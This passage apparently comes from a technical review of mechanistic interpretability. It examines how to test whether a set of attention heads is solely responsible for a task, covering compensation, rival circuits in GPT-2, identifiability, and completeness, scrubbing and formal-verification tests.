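Suppose that removing head A has little effect. A may matter little, it may be one of many heads that share the work, or something else may have made up for its loss. A large effect can mean that the model depends on A, but it can also come from activations that never occur in normal use. Different measurements help to tell these apart:

| Effect of removing A | Explanation | What further tests should find |
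|---|---|---|
| Small | A matters little | Little direct effect, and little extra loss when one removes A along with other heads |
| Small | Many heads share the work | Small direct effects in many heads, and a joint loss close to the sum of the single losses |
| Small | Other components compensate | A large loss once the experimenter holds those components at their normal outputs |
| Large | The model depends on A | A similar loss with averages or outputs from matched prompts, and little loss from random heads in the same layers |
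| Large | The replacement does the damage | A much smaller loss with a gentler replacement, or similar damage from random heads |

The direct effect before removal takes the least compute of these measurements, but it is informative mainly for heads that write the answer themselves. Gao and Gao's readers show this limit. All the heads in their main layers, 21 to 29, together add only 0.14 nats directly, yet removing twenty readers takes away 0.74 nats, because later heads and MLP layers use what the readers collect.

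Holding every component after A fixed prevents compensation, but it also blocks A's normal effects on the answer through later components. A better experiment holds only the suspected compensators fixed. Gupta and colleagues did this with selected heads that responded to the damage, and found that the heads' responses protected the answer at every model size tested. This confirms that the heads compensate, which a rise in their direct effect alone would not, because later components could offset it.

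Comparing the loss from removing heads together with the sum of their separate losses can reveal both duplication and dependence. In each of the earlier toy models, removing A and B together causes a loss of 4, but the separate losses add up to 0 in the OR model, 4 in the SUM model and 8 in the AND model. A joint loss larger than the sum therefore suggests that the heads can stand in for each other, and *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) treats it as the signature of redundancy. Heads with opposing effects can make the comparison harder to interpret. In layers 22 and 23 of Qwen3-4B, with rare words as labels, removing the heads outside the 67 that Gao and Gao had first selected caused a loss of 0.36 nats, while their single effects summed to 0.01. Removing some of those heads alone had improved performance, but it no longer did once the others were gone.

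For logic heads, compensation is most directly relevant to Tulchinskii and colleagues' pruning test, where Llama kept 87% of its margin above chance on the simplest puzzles without its ten best heads. Because they removed all ten together, only heads and MLP layers outside that group could have compensated. They didn't measure the heads' direct effects or hold the rest of the model fixed, so the small loss fits all three explanations in the table. Nguyen and colleagues' removals during written proofs raise the opposite problem, since replacing outputs with zeros may itself have caused some of the collapse.

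Compensation may also occur in logical inference, since it needs some of the same operations. Kim and colleagues' syllogism circuit has heads that copy letters, heads that suppress them, and mover heads that favor the wrong answer. It also relies on induction heads, which may be less prone to self-repair, so the amount of compensation could differ between steps of the same deduction.

The choice of answer words may also affect how many heads are involved. When Gao and Gao replaced arbitrary labels with meaningful ones such as "animal" and "food", they had to add 110 heads to their 79-head circuit in Qwen3-4B. "True" and "false" are also meaningful words, and a model may have many more ways to produce them than to produce an arbitrary label such as "foo".

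## Different circuits for the same task in one model

A second circuit that could do the whole task would challenge the claim of exclusive responsibility more directly than compensation does. Researchers rarely look for one. They usually stop searching once they find a circuit that works, then describe it as "the" circuit for the task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls the assumption behind this practice the functional anisotropy hypothesis, which holds that each ability of a language model resides in one internal mechanism, or nearly one. Chen, Jin and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for other circuits that do the same task and found many.

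### A search that avoids earlier circuits

The search treats GPT-2 small as about 32,500 connections between its input, heads, MLP layers and output. Each connection $e$ gets a trainable number $l_e$, and a function $\sigma$ turns this into a value between 0 and 1, roughly the probability of keeping the connection. Training changes these numbers but not the model's weights. It minimizes

$$P_{\text{wrong}} + w_1 P_{\text{size}} + w_2 P_{\text{rest}} + w_3 P_{\text{reuse}}$$

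where each $w$ sets how much a penalty counts. $P_{\text{wrong}}$ penalizes wrong answers, $P_{\text{size}}$ penalizes keeping many connections, and $P_{\text{rest}}$, the completeness term, penalizes a complement that can still do the task. All three come from the method in *Sheaf Discovery*. The new term is

$$P_{\text{reuse}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

where $E$ is the set of all connections and $R$ is the set that earlier searches selected. The search can still reuse a connection in $R$, but at a cost.

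To test a circuit, Chen, Jin and colleagues set every connection outside it to zero and measure how often the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. On the name-choosing task (IOI), they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that were both 100% accurate. The circuits share 96 of the 2,351 connections that either one uses, or 4.1%. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46 connections, so the overlap is about twice what chance would produce, although the researchers describe it as close to chance.

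The results were similar on grammar tasks and on completing the documentation of a Python function. The table shows the overlap between two circuits found with the penalty, the overlap between two found with only a different random start, and the number of connections shared by 20 circuits found with the penalty.

| Task | Accuracy of the two penalized circuits | Overlap with penalty | Overlap without penalty | In all 20 circuits | In at least one of 20 |
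|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% | 11 | 7,382 |
| "Herself" or "himself" | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% | 15 | 5,791 |
| "Herself" or "themselves" | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 21.1% | 10 | 4,890 |
| "These eyes" or "these eye" | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 22.8% | 17 | 3,440 |
| Python documentation | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% | 18 | 7,314 |

Chen, Jin and colleagues take the shrinking intersection as evidence that the circuits don't converge on a common core, but the name-choosing result could support the opposite conclusion. Every search on that task kept the same 11 connections despite the penalty for reuse, and those 11 alone were over 90% accurate. An average circuit keeps 2.9% of the connections, so 20 random selections of that size would almost certainly have none in common. The 11 shared connections look like a common core, even if each circuit also contains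 hundreds of connections that others lack.

Other search methods also find varying circuits, even when they don't use a penalty. Changing the arbitrary order of the heads within a layer changed which connections ACDC kept. EAP returned different circuits when the researchers changed only the names in the prompts. In Pythia 160M, the penalized search again found circuits with little in common, though their average accuracy on the name-choosing task was only about 80%.

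### Why the rest of the model fails

When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed the smaller of the two name-choosing circuits, the rest of the model scored 46.2%. Without the larger one, it scored 45.8%. Both scores are close to guessing. The model failed without the smaller circuit even though it still had 1,193 of the 1,289 connections (93%) in the larger one, which does the task perfectly by itself. The smaller circuit therefore left out most of another working circuit, although researchers usually read scores this low as a sign that a circuit has left out nothing important.

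Two toy models show how one model can have different circuits for the same task. In the first, the answer needs a shared component S and either A or B. In the second, A and B each add 4 to the logit difference and D subtracts 4.

| Toy model | Intact | One circuit alone | Everything else | Rival circuit alone | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared component | 4 | {S, A}: 4 | {B}: 0 | {S, B}: 4 | {A}: 0 |
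| Opposing component | 4 | {A}: 4 | {B, D}: 0 | {B}: 4 | {A, D}: 0 |

All four circuits match the intact model, and all four complements score zero, but each circuit leaves out a component that can produce the answer. In the model with an opposing component, the competing circuits share no components.

Either explanation could apply to GPT-2. The 96 shared connections are missing from both complements, and both circuits may need some of them. Each complement also includes about 30,000 connections that neither circuit uses. These carried nothing when the circuits ran alone, and some may make the model less likely to choose the right name. Putting the 96 connections back into a complement would help show which explanation is right. If accuracy returned to nearly 100%, it had dropped only because those connections were missing.

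The low complement scores also result partly from the search, because the completeness term favors circuits whose removal makes the rest of the model perform badly. A search could satisfy that term by including one connection that every route to the answer needs, without including every route.

Chen, Yang and colleagues argue that a circuit must contain every connection of every gate if it passes both faithfulness and collapse on removal. The toy model with a shared component also limits this argument, which holds for each gate separately. In the toy model, an OR gate feeds an AND gate, and the experimenter sees only the final answer. Removing S alone makes that answer collapse, so {S, A} passes both tests without B. The stricter completeness test of Wang and colleagues, which removes the same parts from the circuit and the model, would detect that B is missing here, but not in the model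 with an opposing component, where B and D cancel.

### A circuit of three connections

Starting from the 11 common connections, Chen, Jin and colleagues searched for the smallest set that could still do the name-choosing task. They found a chain of three connections that runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the values of head 10.7, and then to the output. With every other connection set to zero, the chain was 86.7% accurate.

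They then removed connections in the chain from the otherwise intact model. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or 99.9%, while removing any two lowered it to between 31.3% and 31.6%, and removing all three lowered it to 31.2%. They correctly conclude that no single connection is indispensable. But cutting one link already breaks the chain, so cutting a second should do no further damage through that chain. The large drop must come from something else that these connections do, and it is unclear why removing any pair gives almost the same score. A score of 31% is well below chance, so the damaged model favors the wrong name on about two-thirds of the prompts.

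The choice of head is just as surprising. Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers that Wang and colleagues found, and it lowers the logit of whichever name it attends to. It is hard to see how a circuit that runs through it could choose the right name 87% of the time.

The head may behave differently in the isolated circuit because of how the researchers isolated it. The chain supplies information only to the head's values, while the head's queries and keys get zeros as input. Every position then has the same query and the same key, so the head must spread its attention evenly over the whole sentence. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it would lower the logit of "John" for two mentions and that of "Mary" for only one. The circuit would therefore favor "Mary" because it penalizes the name that occurs more often. In the intact model, the head's queries and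 keys work normally, so it can attend mostly to "Mary" and lower that name's logit.

This explanation is inferred from the design of the test, and Chen, Jin and colleagues do not report it as a result. Examining the head's attention weights inside the isolated circuit would confirm or refute the first part of the explanation. If the explanation is right, the three connections can solve the task, but GPT-2 normally solves it another way.

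Chen, Jin and colleagues write that the rival circuits are "already present and active during standard model operation", unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage. Their main evidence is that each circuit works when they silence everything outside it. This shows what the connections can do in a heavily altered model, but not that the intact model gets its answer from them. The larger circuits might also work differently when everything else is running.

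When Chen, Jin and colleagues banned all three connections from the search, the search found no circuit above 80% accuracy on the full task. But when they split the prompts into two templates, they found accurate circuits for each without the banned connections. They argue that the three connections seem indispensable as a group only because the task combines two different patterns.

But splitting the task may make it much easier. In one template, as in "Friends Jason and Dustin found a necklace at the office. Dustin gave it to", the right answer is always the first name, and in the other it is always the second. A circuit for just one template could choose by position without detecting which name occurs twice. The new circuits may therefore be solving a simpler problem, in which case they don't show that the full task can be done without the three connections.

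*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from one variant of a task often fail on another, including on the name-choosing task, and concluded that variants can rely on different mechanisms. Such failures could also come from shortcuts, because a search on one variant can discard parts of the model that the variant doesn't need, even if the intact model uses the same mechanism for both.

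### Why many circuits might exist

Chen, Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect more than one circuit for the same task. If each connection adds a fixed amount to each logit, regardless of what else is in the circuit, then a circuit's effect is the sum of its connections' effects. Two different circuits would then have nearly the same effect if their connections' effects had nearly the same sum.

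There are $\binom{E}{s}$ ways to choose $s$ connections from $E$. For each choice, one records the total effect on $D$ logits, counting every logit on every prompt separately, and rounds each total to the nearest multiple of $\delta$. If no connection changes a logit by more than $B$, the number of possible rounded results is at most

$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^D$$

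If there are more circuits than rounded results, two circuits must share a result, so their effects on every logit differ by at most $\delta$. To show that two such circuits can also have little overlap, the proof requires

$$\frac{\binom{E}{s}}{K} > 1 + V_\tau$$

where $V_\tau$ is an upper bound on how many circuits overlap with a given one by more than a chosen share $\tau$. Finally, if the full model's top logit always leads by at least $\gamma$, any circuit whose logits stay within less than $\gamma/2$ of the model's will give the same answers.

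The proof ignores normalization and treats the effects of connections as approximately linear. Its most important assumption is that the circuits' logits stay close to the full model's. Counting can show that two circuits resemble each other, but two equally useless circuits may also have nearly the same sum, so the circuits' resemblance to the model comes from the assumption about logits.

The counting condition is also very hard to meet. In the proof, each head and each MLP layer counts as one removable connection, which gives 156 in GPT-2 small and therefore fewer than $2^{156}$ circuits of any given size. $K$ at least doubles with every logit recorded, so the guarantee no longer holds by 156 logits. GPT-2 produces 50,257 logits for a single prompt, which would be too many even with the 32,500 connections in the experiments. If only the logits of the two names were recorded, the guarantee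 would still fail after fewer than 80 prompts.

Rival circuits may still be likely, because logits on similar prompts tend to move together and the number of results that occur may therefore be far smaller than $K$. But the theorem doesn't establish that GPT-2 has such circuits, and the evidence for them comes from the searches.

### The case for a common mechanism

Two circuits can use different connections between the same heads. Chen, Jin and colleagues checked for this by comparing nodes, the units that the connections join. The two name-choosing circuits share 64.2% of the nodes that either one uses, and across all tasks this overlap ranges from 49.0% to 93.0%. The researchers conclude that the circuits differ mainly in how information flows between components, not in which components they contain.

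The study didn't find two separate sets of heads that each do the task, or a small set that does it. Each name-choosing circuit uses about 70% of the nodes, and two random selections of that size would have in common about 54% of the nodes used by either. The search penalized connections, which didn't discourage it from using many heads or reusing those in earlier circuits. A penalty on reusing heads would test more directly whether one set of heads is solely responsible for the task.

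High overlap in components is also weak evidence for a mechanism specific to one task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits for unrelated tasks consist largely of the same MLP layers, and that removing one task's circuit hurts performance on another task about as much as removing the other task's own circuit.

The replacement values matter here too, because zeros can mislead. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports that zeroing 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B lowered the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons changed almost nothing. Replacing the same 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions also changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so they can't have carried much information about any particular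 city.

Results from ACDC support the same conclusion. With zeros as the replacement values, its runs on the name-choosing task shared 302 connections, or 14% of an average circuit. When Chen, Jin and colleagues used values from another prompt instead, the runs shared 174, about half of an average circuit. These circuits were also much smaller, averaging 353 connections instead of 2,195, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the replacement method.

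Agreement between runs depends even more on what the circuit has to reproduce. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with two goals. When a circuit only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair of runs had an overlap of 0.064. When it had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap rose to 0.34. On the Python task, it rose from 0.109 to 0.344.

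They argue that matching every probability forces the search to keep connections unrelated to the task, making the method look more stable than it is. That may be true of some connections. But the looser goal also allows circuits that reach the right answer in a different way from the model, as the three-connection chain may do. A circuit meant to explain the model's behavior should arguably match more of that behavior. Even with the stricter goal, an overlap of 0.34 is far from a unique circuit.

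*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case that different circuits can be versions of one mechanism. (Niu also co-wrote *All Circuits Lead to Rome*.) The researchers studied a copying task, in which the model has to continue a sequence of random words once it begins to repeat. They ran ACDC on words of different frequencies in five Pythia models, and repeated each search three times with fresh examples.

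In Pythia 1.4B, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three repeats, but each circuit worked about as well on the other repeats' examples as on its own. In every model above 70M parameters, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five frequency conditions recovered at least 99% of a full circuit's accuracy. The heads recurred more reliably than the connections. In Pythia 1.4B, all 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of induction heads were in the core shared by every condition.

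Makou and colleagues give three possible reasons why circuits vary. The search may be unstable, one mechanism may contain several subsets that are each enough to do the task, or the model may have independent routes to the answer. Their results support the first two, and they say that only targeted removal of several circuits could establish the third. Their searches didn't penalize overlap, so a search that did might have found independent routes that theirs missed. The evidence that the name-choosing circuits are independent routes is also incomplete.

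They also found that tests on whole components can make a circuit look better than it is. When they kept every outgoing connection of each component in the common core, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the selected connections. Most tests of attention heads keep all of a head's outgoing connections.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make and obtained circuits for the same task that were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test whether two such circuits are interchangeable rather than assume it.

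### Whether an explanation can be unique

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in the same sense, that is, whether only one explanation of a given behavior meets a given set of standards.

They used networks small enough to check nearly everything. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran each possible circuit as a separate network, with everything else removed, and found 85 that made no errors. When they tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't give a unique answer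 either. They tried two candidate algorithms and found perfect matches for both, in 159 places altogether.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The median fell when a network had to compute several logic gates at once, up to about four. Similarly, in Edge Pruning, requiring a circuit to reproduce more of the model's output allowed fewer alternatives.

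Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that does nothing, because Méloux and colleagues didn't require circuits to be minimal. They also tested only whether a circuit reproduces the network's answers, not what happens when it is removed. Adding a removal test would presumably exclude many candidates, but the rival circuits in GPT-2 show that more than one can remain.

They acknowledge that large language models may not have the same problem, but argue that anyone who thinks so should explain why it would disappear. Chen, Jin and colleagues regard the toy networks as evidence about how networks pack many functions into the same neurons, not about circuits in transformers. Makou and colleagues see their results as evidence that the problem persists in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

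Yavuz tested whether circuits in language models are unique, using questions that need two steps, such as naming the uncle of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and gave them the values they take when the model is asked only for the main character. This often changed the model's preferred answer, for example from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too.

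Such pairs were more common when the model was unsure. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where its original preference was below 4 logits, and in 4 of 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirming. The experiment shows only that different neurons can overturn an answer, which is easier than producing one.

Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who wants to predict or control a model may be satisfied with any explanation that allows it. Two faithful circuits would then be no more of a problem than two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. But the claim that one circuit is solely responsible for a task is also a claim about everything outside that circuit, and it would be false if the intact model also used another circuit to perform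 the task.

None of these studies tested deduction from premises. The toy networks computed logic gates, but from two numerical inputs, and the two-step questions relied on facts the models had memorized. It remains open whether the models have other circuits that do the same tasks as the syllogism circuit of Kim and colleagues or the 13 heads in *A Implies B*, because two different circuits can pass the kind of tests that both studies used.

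## Tests that would support a claim of completeness

Someone who claims that ten heads "and no others" carry out an inference has to test everything else in the model. Let $S$ be the selected components, $K$ any part of $S$, and $J$ any set of components outside $S$. With $F$ for the average logit difference and $M \setminus K$ for the model without $K$, the claim is that

$$|F(M \setminus K) - F(M \setminus (K \cup J))| \le \varepsilon$$

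for every $K$ and every $J$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that the researcher sets in advance. With $K$ empty, this covers the ordinary run, where removing anything outside the set may change the answer by at most $\varepsilon$. The other choices of $K$ cover backups. If $J$ is everything outside $S$, the formula becomes Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which therefore tries only one $J$ out of a huge number.

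Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads and 32 MLP layers, so there are $2^{1056}$ combinations of $K$ and $J$, a 318-digit number. Any practical test can cover only a small part of them.

### Removing every subset of the selected heads

If the selected set is small, one can at least test every subset $K$. Each subset takes two runs per prompt, one with the full model and one with only the circuit. The table assumes 500 prompts and a machine that processes 100 prompts per second.

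| Selected heads | Subsets | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 million | 3 hours |
| 13 | 8,192 | 8 million | 23 hours |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 billion | 4 months |
| 26 | about 67 million | 67 billion | 21 years |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 1.07 trillion | 340 years |

The work is easy to divide, so a thousand machines could test a 26-head circuit in about eight days. One machine could test the 13 heads from *A Implies B* in a day.

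If every subset passes, the components outside the set do not compensate overall when parts of the set are removed. The test can still miss outside components whose effects cancel each other.

A high incompleteness score can also mean either that a circuit lacks a component or that it contains one it shouldn't. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván describe a toy model in which A does the whole task and two other components always output +1 and −1. The circuit {A, +1} fails the completeness test, but either adding −1 or removing +1 fixes it. All three components together also pass the minimality test, because removing either constant alone ruins the output. The test would have to remove both at once to show that the model doesn't need them.

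### Searching for the worst subset

Larger sets can be sampled instead, but sampling supports a much weaker claim. If 3,000 random subsets all pass, one can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of subsets would fail. For 26 heads, that still allows about 67,000 failing subsets. Deliberately searching for subsets that fail is more informative. Wang and colleagues' greedy search found failures that their random subsets had missed. But a search may find no failures because it is a poor search.

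*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard such searches are in principle. One problem it covers, circuit robustness, is to decide whether a network's output for a given input stays the same no matter which neurons one removes from a set $H$, up to a given number. If $H$ contains every neuron outside a circuit and the limit is the size of $H$, a "yes" means that removing outside neurons, alone or in any combination, doesn't change the output for that input when the rest of the network is intact.

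Deciding whether every subset leaves the output unchanged has been proved coNP-complete. If somebody finds a subset that changes the output, one run is enough to verify it. There is no known general method for confirming that no such subset exists that stays practical as networks grow. A claim that the selected heads are exclusively responsible for logical inference is similarly hard to confirm, though a single counterexample can refute it.

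When $H$ is small, there are few enough subsets to manage, so testing the subsets of a 13-head circuit is feasible. But the claim of exclusive responsibility is about the components outside the circuit, and there are usually a thousand or more of them.

Adolfi and colleagues also showed that deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete for a single input, and harder still if the circuit has to work for every possible input. Their proofs cover the worst case for multi-layer perceptrons, the kind of network that makes up a transformer's MLP layers. A particular trained model could be easier, although they think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise.

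### Replacing everything outside the set

Replacing everything outside $S$ at once takes only one run per prompt. The harder part is accounting honestly for the MLP layers, which the tests of most circuits discussed so far left running. If those layers count as candidates, ten heads alone will very likely fail the test. The researcher then has to add MLP layers to the set or limit the claim to heads.

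Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) extends this kind of replacement to a whole explanation, including what each component computes. In one example, a network receives three numbers. According to the explanation, component A checks whether the first is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, C is irrelevant, and D combines the results from A and B. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's output on one input should work equally well on the other. C's output can come from any input. The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as the explanation allows, all in the same run, and measures how far performance falls.

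Redwood Research uses values from other inputs to test whether a component carries no information needed for the task. Setting the component's output to zero would instead test whether the model can do without that output. The procedure treats MLP layers like any other component, so it could test a complete account of the jompus task. But Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the procedure separates every path through the model, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

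Causal scrubbing can also miss components that cancel each other. When several components treated as irrelevant feed into the same place, the algorithm takes all their values from one random input, so two that normally cancel still do. One remedy that takes little compute is to divide the outside components into random halves and replace one half at a time. Each division separates a given pair about half the time, so the chance that ten divisions never separate them is about 1 in 1,000. This works best when few other outside components have effects, because those effects could hide the difference.

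### Hypothesis tests and random controls

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, came closest to a direct statistical test of whether a circuit is solely responsible for a task. They reasoned that if it is, the rest of the model should be unable to do the task, so its scores on individual prompts should be unrelated to the full model's scores. They call this independence and check it with a permutation test, which compares the observed relation between the two sets of scores with the relation after shuffling.

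They added two other strict tests. For equivalence, the circuit should beat the full model on about half of the prompts (40–60% in their experiments). For minimality, removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that they had added to it. They applied all three to six published circuits:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
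| Two programs compiled into transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated phrase, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing a name (IOI), GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a range of years, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Only the compiled circuits passed every test, and both circuits from GPT-2 small failed them all. The independence result for the name-choosing circuit means the rest of the model still had information relevant to the task after the circuit was removed.

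Passing the independence test is weaker evidence than failing it. A pass means that the test detected no relation, which is more likely with fewer prompts, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their test misses a real one. A circuit can also pass even if the rest of the model contains a backup that does the task perfectly. If the backup gives the right answer a lead of exactly 4 on every prompt, its score never varies, so it is independent of the full model's score.

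Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones. The two GPT-2 circuits matched the full model better than random circuits containing 90% of its connections. Finding such a circuit by luck is therefore unlikely, but the circuit may still be incomplete. They also tested removal by substituting values from a corrupted prompt. On these two tasks, replacing the entire model's values did less damage than replacing only the circuit's, so a collapse on removal can partly reflect the choice of replacement prompts.

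Even if the selected heads do more damage than all $R$ random control sets, a test based on rank alone can't give a p-value below $1/(R+1)$. With seven random restarts, Tulchinskii and colleagues could therefore reach 0.125 at best. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 random sets, and reaching 0.01 takes 99. The random sets should come from the same layers as the selected heads and ideally have outputs of similar size.

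Even a perfect result against random controls is weak evidence that a circuit is solely responsible for a behavior. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a program to find circuits in GPT-2 small and tried it on two simple logic tasks. One uses the prompt "Statement A is true. Statement B matches statement A. Statement B is", and the answer is "true". Without further training, the program returned a circuit of 1,175 connections that contained all five components named in earlier work. Removing it eliminated nearly all of the behavior, and random circuits of the same size did not work at all. Although this circuit had passed every check, after a little extra training on the task the program found one with only 290 connections that matched the model better, scoring 0.92 instead of 0.83 out of 1.

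### One task, one replacement, one tolerance

Miller and colleagues compared how seven earlier studies had tested their circuits, and no two had used the same method. They then varied the method on Wang and colleagues' name-choosing circuit, which had recovered 87% of the model's logit difference in the original test. Keeping only the circuit's connections, instead of whole heads, raised the score substantially, to a median well above 100% in the version that best matched the published description of the circuit. Using outputs from single prompts instead of averages lowered the score, and averaging over more prompts raised it.

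The score even depended on whether the results were averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit gives 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 80%, but averaging the two percentages gives 125%. The scores also varied so much between prompts that Miller and colleagues concluded the circuit was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. A completeness test should therefore measure the size of the change on each prompt before averaging.

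Better measurement can't always identify a single correct circuit, even when every step of the model is known, because the answer can depend on how a component is removed. Miller and colleagues showed this in a model made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries nothing the program uses except the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection doesn't belong in the circuit if the test replaces its value with one from another input, since that changes nothing, but it does belong if the test sets the value to zero, since that destroys the positions. Once the researchers used matching replacement values for the search and the reference circuit, all three search methods they tried recovered the circuit perfectly.

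The prompts restrict the claim in the same way, as Kim and colleagues' syllogism circuit showed when it fell short on negated arguments.

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ matters because no measurement can show that an effect is exactly zero. Suppose a researcher removes each of the 1,046 components outside a set of ten heads, and each effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. Estimating every average effect to within 0.05 logits, with 95% confidence that all the estimates are that accurate, takes about 1,700 prompts. But 1,046 effects of 0.05 logits each could add up to 52 logits, so $\varepsilon$ has to apply to groups of components as well as to single ones.

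If a set passes every test, the results would support the claim that nothing outside it contributes more than $\varepsilon$ to this logit difference, on prompts of this kind and with these replacement values. They would not support the claim if any of these conditions were dropped.

### Proofs instead of samples

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced sampling with proof. They call a circuit $C$ patching-robust if, for each of a set of test inputs $x$,

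$$\|f_C(x \mid \alpha) - f_M(x)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \alpha$$

where $f_M$ is the full model's output and $f_C(x \mid \alpha)$ is the circuit's output when the components outside it have the values $\alpha$. These values can come from any input in a continuous region, which contains infinitely many inputs. This is very close to the claim that nothing outside the circuit contributes more than a stated amount.

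The proof uses two joined copies of the network. One processes $x$, except that its components outside the circuit take their values from the other copy, which processes some input from the region. A program called a verifier then calculates limits on how far the output can move. If the limits stay within $\delta$, no input in the region can change the circuit's output by more than $\delta$.

Hadad and colleagues tested the method on four small image classifiers. Circuits found in the usual way, with zeros or averages as replacements, met the condition in only 33–63% of cases. Circuits found with the verifier always met it and were about the same size, but finding them took between 3 and 90 minutes, compared with under a second for the usual search. They acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models, so nobody can yet apply this method to the heads of an 8B language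 model.

They also prove results about how small a circuit is, but these don't show that components outside the circuit have no effect. One of their examples has six components whose outputs, each 0 or 1, combine by XOR (written $\oplus$), which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The first component outputs $x_2$, the next two both output $x_1$, another two both output $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and the last always outputs 0. Each matching pair cancels, so the whole network outputs $x_2$, and the first component alone is the smallest possible circuit. But removing one copy of $x_1$ changes the result whenever $x_1$ is 1, and removing one copy of $x_1 \oplus x_2$ changes it whenever $x_1 \oplus x_2$ is 1, so four components outside the smallest circuit affect the output.

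The example also shows a weakness of patching-robustness. The circuit passes if all the outside values come from the same input, because the two copies of $x_1$ still match, but it would fail if the values could come from different inputs. Some of the paper's strongest results assume that any mixture of possible values is also possible, which isn't true of this network.

### Models with a known answer

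A test that finds nothing missing from a circuit is more convincing if it has detected missing components in models whose circuits are known. Tracr compiles programs into such models, but their weights may look quite unlike those of a trained network.

*InterpBench* (2024) contains 85 transformers trained to follow the circuits of Tracr programs, and one trained to follow a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' name-choosing circuit. The training also discourages components outside the planted circuit from affecting the output, so the planted circuit is, at least approximately, the only part of the model responsible for it.

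The name-choosing model has six layers, each with four heads and an MLP, for a total of 30 components. Covering every combination of $K$ and $J$ in the formula at the start of this section would take about 1.07 billion removals, which might be feasible for such a small model. It would be more practical to leave one component off the list of a planted circuit and check whether the tests detect the omission. If they detected it in all 86 models, one could be 95% confident that the miss rate for models of this kind is below about 3.5%. Large language models may still be harder, because their components often have several functions.

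The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, compares methods for finding circuits, mostly on ordinary trained models. Nobody knows the full circuits of those models, so a good score can show that one method beats another but not that the circuit it found is complete.

Korznikov and colleagues' Sparse Transformer falls in between. At every token, exactly 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer are active, so researchers can see which neurons produced the layer's output. The architecture doesn't show which neurons form a circuit, so Korznikov and colleagues still had to search for the circuits. They did this for 15 further predictions, and for 14 of them, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to give the predicted word at least 95% of its usual probability. The median was 12. The model's attention heads are ordinary, so it is better suited to testing claims about neurons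 than claims about heads.

### Selecting heads by removal and patching together

Better selection could also make a claim of completeness more plausible. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, chose heads by how well they do as a group on two tests at once. Their prompts contain 200 letters, each B or C, and the researchers measured how the logit difference between two answer words changes when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150. With $\Delta$ for this change, the two scores are

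$$\text{shrink} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{ablated}}|}{|\Delta|} \qquad \text{match} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

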